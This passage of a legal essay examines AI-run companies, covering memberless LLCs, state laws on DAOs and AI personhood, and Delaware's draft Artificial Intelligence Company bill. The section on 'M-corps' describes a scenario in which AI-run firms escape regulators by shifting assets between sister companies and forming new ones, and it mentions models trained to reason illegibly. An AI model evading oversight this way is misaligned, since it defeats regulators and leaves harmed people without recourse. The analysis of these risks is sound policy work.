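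He doubted that this could happen in time. If profitable algorithmic entities already existed when the debate began, they could spend money to influence it, because the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United* (2010) that corporations have a constitutional right to spend on elections. They might also claim equal protection under the law. LoPucki's standard is demanding, since he asks whether law can keep such companies from existing anywhere. Limiting the harm they do in one country would require much less.

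### Regulating the harm

Bayern took roughly this position in his 2019 essay and his book *Autonomous Organizations* (2021), arguing that the law should regulate harmful conduct directly and that a software-run company can still be sued and dissolved. A rule against dumping waste, for example, applies no matter who decided to dump it. This approach works even when nobody knows who or what controls the company. But it mostly takes effect after the damage is done, and a company with few assets has little to lose.

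*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) makes a stronger claim about dissolution, arguing that every AI-run corporation already has an off-switch because states create companies and may dissolve them at their discretion. American LLC law gives states less discretion than that. Under RULLCA, a state official can dissolve a company only on one of the listed grounds, and a memberless company has no member who could apply to a court. LoPucki also cites American decisions holding that only the courts of the state of formation can dissolve a company. The state best placed to dissolve a company is therefore the one that charged a fee to register it.

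Another objection is that companies run by people already behave in the way LoPucki fears. In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, Kuipers (2012) described corporations as artificial agents that already live among us, and thought them a more pressing problem than a robot takeover. He wanted ways to make all corporations behave as responsible members of society. The comparison is fair for fines, which a human-run company may also treat as a cost of business, but it does not answer the point that executives risk prison and software does not.

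Some writers would use companies to make AI easier to hold to account. Because it is hard to tell which of many short-lived AI agents did something, *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that they act through "A-corps", companies that AI runs but humans own. A victim would then have a lasting entity to sue and could trace it to a responsible person. LoPucki feared that software could hide behind a company's identity. In this proposal that identity helps the victim, but only because the company has owners, which a memberless LLC does not.

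Daniel Gervais, a law professor, and John Nay, an AI researcher, took seriously the possibility that AI could already run an LLC. In *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* (2023), they proposed making AI systems obey the law. This would deal with software that harms people because its designer was careless. It would do less to stop the founder LoPucki worried about most, one who wants a criminal company and chooses software that will break the law. Stopping that founder would require compulsory software standards, the first of LoPucki's four changes.

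Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, proposes a property-law remedy for software with no traceable owner, where a program goes on earning money untaxed after its owner has vanished. The program would belong to the first person who gains decrypted access and takes custody of it, and Fagan would add a bounty where it is not worth capturing for its own sake. This scheme fits the memberless LLC badly because the founder has transferred the software to the company, which therefore owns it.

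### Companies that copy themselves

In late 2026 Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, returned to LoPucki's point about copying. Markovic reports that they call companies run by AI "M-corps", short for machine corporations. In their scenario, thousands of M-corps are registered in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the European Union. When a regulator pursues some of them, the group files court challenges all at once, moves its assets to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them.

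The paper also says that an M-corp's guilt could be hard to prove. Corporate guilt often depends on what employees intended, but the evidence of an M-corp's intentions would be in records of its software's reasoning, which could run to millions of documents or more. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to read.

The scenario is a projection, and courts have some means of responding to it. LoPucki observed that a judge has a basis for disregarding the separate existence of companies controlled by one person. He thought that copies of a program would escape this, but it is not obvious why a judge should treat a hundred companies running the same software for the same purpose as unrelated. *How to Count AIs* recommends that courts show little tolerance for such maneuvers, given how easily AI can form new companies. Its proposal relies on reaching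 human owners, though, so for M-corps without owners, a court would have to reach the assets of the sister companies, some of which might be abroad.

According to Markovic, Hoel and Aguirre would let a company operate only if a known person genuinely controls it and answers for its conduct. They would also ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, and they suggest that stricter international standards against money laundering could cut M-corps off from banks. They concede that they have not settled how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another, and that they do not know how to stop people from taking money to pose as the accountable human, a service nominee directors already sell.

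## Laws that admit or forbid companies run by software, 2018 to 2026

State legislatures began passing laws on software and legal status in 2018, four years after Bayern's first essay. Some of these laws let code help run a company, while others deny that AI can be a legal person. Neither kind deals directly with an LLC that has lost its members.

### Companies governed by code

Vermont created the "blockchain-based" LLC in 2018. A blockchain is a shared record of the kind Bitcoin uses, and programs stored on one can count votes or move money automatically. Vermont lets an LLC govern itself wholly or partly through blockchain technology if its operating agreement describes the company's purpose, its voting procedures, its response to security breaches and how a person becomes a member. The state's ordinary LLC act, a version of RULLCA, governs everything else, including the duty to keep an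 agent in the state to receive lawsuits. Vermont confirmed that code can make a company's decisions, as Bayern's method requires, but did not address whether the company can continue without members.

In 2021 Wyoming passed a law letting decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, register as LLCs. DAOs make decisions through programs on a blockchain, usually by counting members' votes. Under the law, a DAO could choose to be "algorithmically managed", which meant that its programs managed it. But it needed at least one member and a registered agent in Wyoming, and it would dissolve if it approved no proposals and took no action for a year. Its programs also had to be updatable, which ruled out LoPucki's algorithmic entity, whose software no human can modify. In 2022 the legislature amended the law to give management to the members, either alone or together with the programs.

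Carla Reyes, a law professor, examined such laws in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (2021). She found that scholars of corporate personhood and scholars of AI personhood seldom drew on each other's work, and that neither group's theories fitted businesses run by code. She concluded that lawmakers should base the legal treatment of such a business on how its technology and the people around it work. Under that approach, a DAO with hundreds of voting members and an LLC controlled by one program could deserve different rules, even though people call both autonomous.

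### Laws against AI personhood

Idaho's one-sentence 2022 statute provides that, whatever other laws say, artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood" in the state. North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a person in 2023. Utah passed a law recognizing DAOs in 2023, and in 2024 it barred government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI.

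Idaho's ban on personhood would probably not stop a memberless LLC, because the legal person is the company, not the software. A challenger could argue that the arrangement gives software personhood in substance, but the statute is about who holds legal status. The ban on personhood for "inanimate objects" cannot cover companies either, because it would then abolish every corporation in Idaho.

A law restricting control would be a bigger obstacle. Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them personhood, and forbid them to own property or serve as a company's officer, director or manager. The property rule would not affect a memberless LLC, because the company itself owns the property. The rule on managers might apply. A founder could argue that nobody had appointed the software to any post, but a judge could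 reply that software whose every decision binds the company is in effect its manager. Even if Ohio clearly banned software from managing companies, founders could form the company in another state.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware has gone furthest toward admitting AI. In July 2025, officials announced plans for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a state relaxes some of its rules (Delaware Department of State, *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*, 2025). After the legislature passed a resolution on the subject, a subcommittee began work on a framework for testing AI agents (software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) in corporate governance (Delaware AI Commission, *Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission Annual Report 2025*, 2025).

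The result was a draft bill for a new kind of entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company or AIC. When the proposal emerged in June 2026, the news outlet Spotlight Delaware reported that its principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger. On July 14, John Nay and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, presented it to a national audience. Nay co-wrote the 2023 *Science* essay with Gervais and founded Norm Ai, the company leading the state's work with industry on the plan.

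*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) starts from that essay's argument that nothing in several states' law clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company. The Innovation Attorney, a lawyer's newsletter, also traces the legal argument to the essay. Bayern had made a version of the argument nine years earlier, but neither the article nor the draft bill mentions him, so they give no evidence that his work influenced the plan.

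Patibanda-Sanchez had earlier sounded more cautious about existing law. According to Government Technology, she said at a meeting of the state's AI commission that agentic AI could perhaps raise money or buy companies but probably could not start an LLC, because the process involves "human touches". Her remark is compatible with Bayern's method, in which a human founder does the paperwork.

### What the agent could do, and who stands behind it

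The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated June 2, sets out the terms. An AIC would be a separate legal entity that could own property, make contracts and pursue any lawful purpose except banking, within the limits of a public statement of its business. As its manager, an AI agent would run the business "without routine human supervision or intervention". The draft defines "person" to include an AI agent only for the role of manager.

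Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the agent could do almost anything a company can do, including filing and defending lawsuits. But under the draft, only the company's owner may start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights.

That owner is the single member every AIC must have. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the member as "a person or an entity", but during the trial it would have to be an entity, since only organizations formed under Delaware law may apply and the successful applicant becomes the member. Human beings are still involved, because the member must give the company's registered agent the name of an individual who acts for it and name an individual as its contact with the regulators.

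The member could retrain or replace the agent, read all the company's records and dissolve the company at any time. If the company lost its agent, the member would have to run the business itself and find a new agent within 30 days. Applicants must also swear that they are technically able to shut the agent down.

### The supervised trial

A company would apply separately for each product or service it wanted to test. It would have to describe the risks to customers and outsiders, explain how it would end the test, and list any state rules it wanted to be exempt from. If another agency administered one of those rules and refused the exemption, its refusal would be final. Criminal and consumer protection law would apply in full.

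A committee with ten voting members would decide on applications, normally within 30 days. The Secretary of State would chair it, and the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court and the head of the AI commission would also sit on it. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the program would end after 30 months.

Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose who its member was, that the test was temporary, that the state did not endorse it, that a liability shield applied and where to complain. Its name would have to include "AIC" or the full phrase, and its public certificate would state that an AI agent managed it. The agent would have to keep a signed record of every action it took. But the public could see little of what regulators learned, because under the draft many of the records submitted to them would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information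 law, as Quinn (2026) points out in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

The draft also addresses the difficulty of proving what a software-run company intended, a problem that Hoel and Aguirre later raised. It presumes that an AI agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and structure, and intends its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. A claimant would therefore not have to prove a motive from the software's records, though the company could try to rebut the presumption.

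### Capital and liability

An AIC would have to be "adequately capitalized". Among other things, its assets would have to exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount, and it would have to hold at least that amount in cash or something close to it. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, which the draft doesn't specify. Insurance would be optional.

The member would ordinarily not be liable for the company's debts, as in any LLC, but the draft adds protection that an ordinary LLC lacks. If the company was adequately capitalized when the harm occurred, a victim could not hold the member liable merely by arguing that the company was the member's instrument or agent. The protection would not cover a member that used the company for fraud or willful lawbreaking, or that allowed business it knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

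Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called this shield too generous and said its supporters had not justified it well enough, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Ann Lipton, who writes on business law, questions whether the shield would protect owners as intended. Jenkins (2026), who reports her view, asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

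The text gives both professors some support. One section provides that the member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. Another obliges the member to keep adding money so that the company stays adequately capitalized, and lets creditors enforce that obligation. If an AIC with $100,000 lost a lawsuit for $5 million, its liabilities would far exceed its assets. On a literal reading, the member would have to make up the difference, and the liability shield would fail in the kind of case it was meant for. If a court instead gave priority to the first section, the victim might recover only the $100,000. The drafters would need to settle which section takes priority before anyone could say how much the shield protects the member.

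### How the state could shut one down

Under the draft, an AIC would dissolve as soon as it had no member, with no 90-day grace period. The draft lists this rule among those an operating agreement may not change. Bayern's argument relies on RULLCA not prohibiting such a change, so it would fail here.

A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could also ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in business disputes, to dissolve an AIC for cause, such as unlawful activity or too little capital. The Secretary of State could instead order an AIC dissolved without going to court, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that its member was breaking the law or acting against public policy. The member could appeal to the committee that the Secretary chairs, but the draft rules out any further appeal.

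### Objections and replies

On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, requesting documents about safety assessments and the industry's part in the plan. TechSpot reports that he warned of possible federal legislation to restrict state AI initiatives. A federal law would avoid the competition between states that worried LoPucki. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

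Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out a conflict of interest, since the official who would run the plan and the founder of the firm building it made the public case for it. The state also has a financial interest. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI commission that a new type of entity would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Company taxes and fees already supply about a third of those revenues.

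Supporters reply that AI agents are doing business anyway. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, told a June meeting that Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms and that nobody was clearly accountable when such agents went wrong. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would fail and push the activity offshore, while a legal entity gives victims a defined target for claims, with money behind it.

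Callahan's example does not support his argument much, because the victim of a loss that an agent causes through a bank's platform can at least identify the bank and perhaps the customer who deployed the agent. An AIC could replace a rich defendant with one that holds only the minimum capital. The supporters' argument is stronger for untraceable software, but people who release such software are unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General. The more persuasive reason for the trial is that legislators would learn how such companies behave before deciding on permanent rules.

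Quinn reported on November 19, 2026, that no one had yet introduced the bill, and *Delaware Wants to Let AI Run Companies* (Clark, 2026) still described it as a proposal on December 1. State Representative Cyndie Romer, a member of the subcommittee, had said that the legislature would not consider it until 2027. The bill would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

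### Beside the memberless LLC

The table compares the draft with a memberless LLC in a state that follows RULLCA, assuming that Bayern's reading is right.

| | Memberless LLC | Delaware AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | None once the founder leaves | Exactly one member |
| If the last member leaves | Continues, if the agreement removes the 90-day rule | Dissolves at once |
| Two companies owning each other | Possible | Not possible between AICs |
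| Source of the software's authority | Private operating agreement | Statute |
| Who can overrule the software | Nobody inside the company | The member |
| Minimum capital | None | Set by the Secretary of State |
| Compulsory insurance | None | None |
| Notice that software is in charge | None required | In the name, the public certificate and notices to customers |
| Who can ask a court to dissolve it | Only a member, so nobody | A creditor or state official |
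| Duration | Indefinite | A test of up to 24 months |

The AIC would pay an annual tax and give its registered agent instructions for notifying the software, which is similar to the conditions Bayern suggested in 2014. But Bayern's conditions were for a company without owners, which the draft would not allow.

The bill would not block Bayern's method either, because it adds two new chapters to Delaware's code and leaves the state's LLC act alone. That act was never the best choice for his method, since it dissolves an LLC with no members unless someone arranges for a new member within a set period. A founder would do better in Maryland or a RULLCA state, where a Delaware statute has no effect. People who want a company with no owner would have no reason to apply for an AIC, which appeals mainly to owners who want profits and protection from liability.

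The draft allows a Delaware LLC to be the member of an AIC and does not expressly require that LLC to have a human owner. If software controlled two ordinary Delaware LLCs that owned each other, one of them might therefore qualify as the AIC's member. The committee would probably refuse the application once it asked about the applicant's key personnel, but refusal would be at its discretion.

If the bill passed, an opponent of the memberless LLC could also cite it in court, arguing that legislators would hardly need a special act if ordinary companies could already put software in charge. A defender could answer that the act offers a broader liability shield and exemptions from state rules, which no ordinary LLC can give itself. That answer seems sound, and the opponent's argument would in any case be weak outside Delaware, since one state's legislature cannot settle what another state's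 legislature meant.
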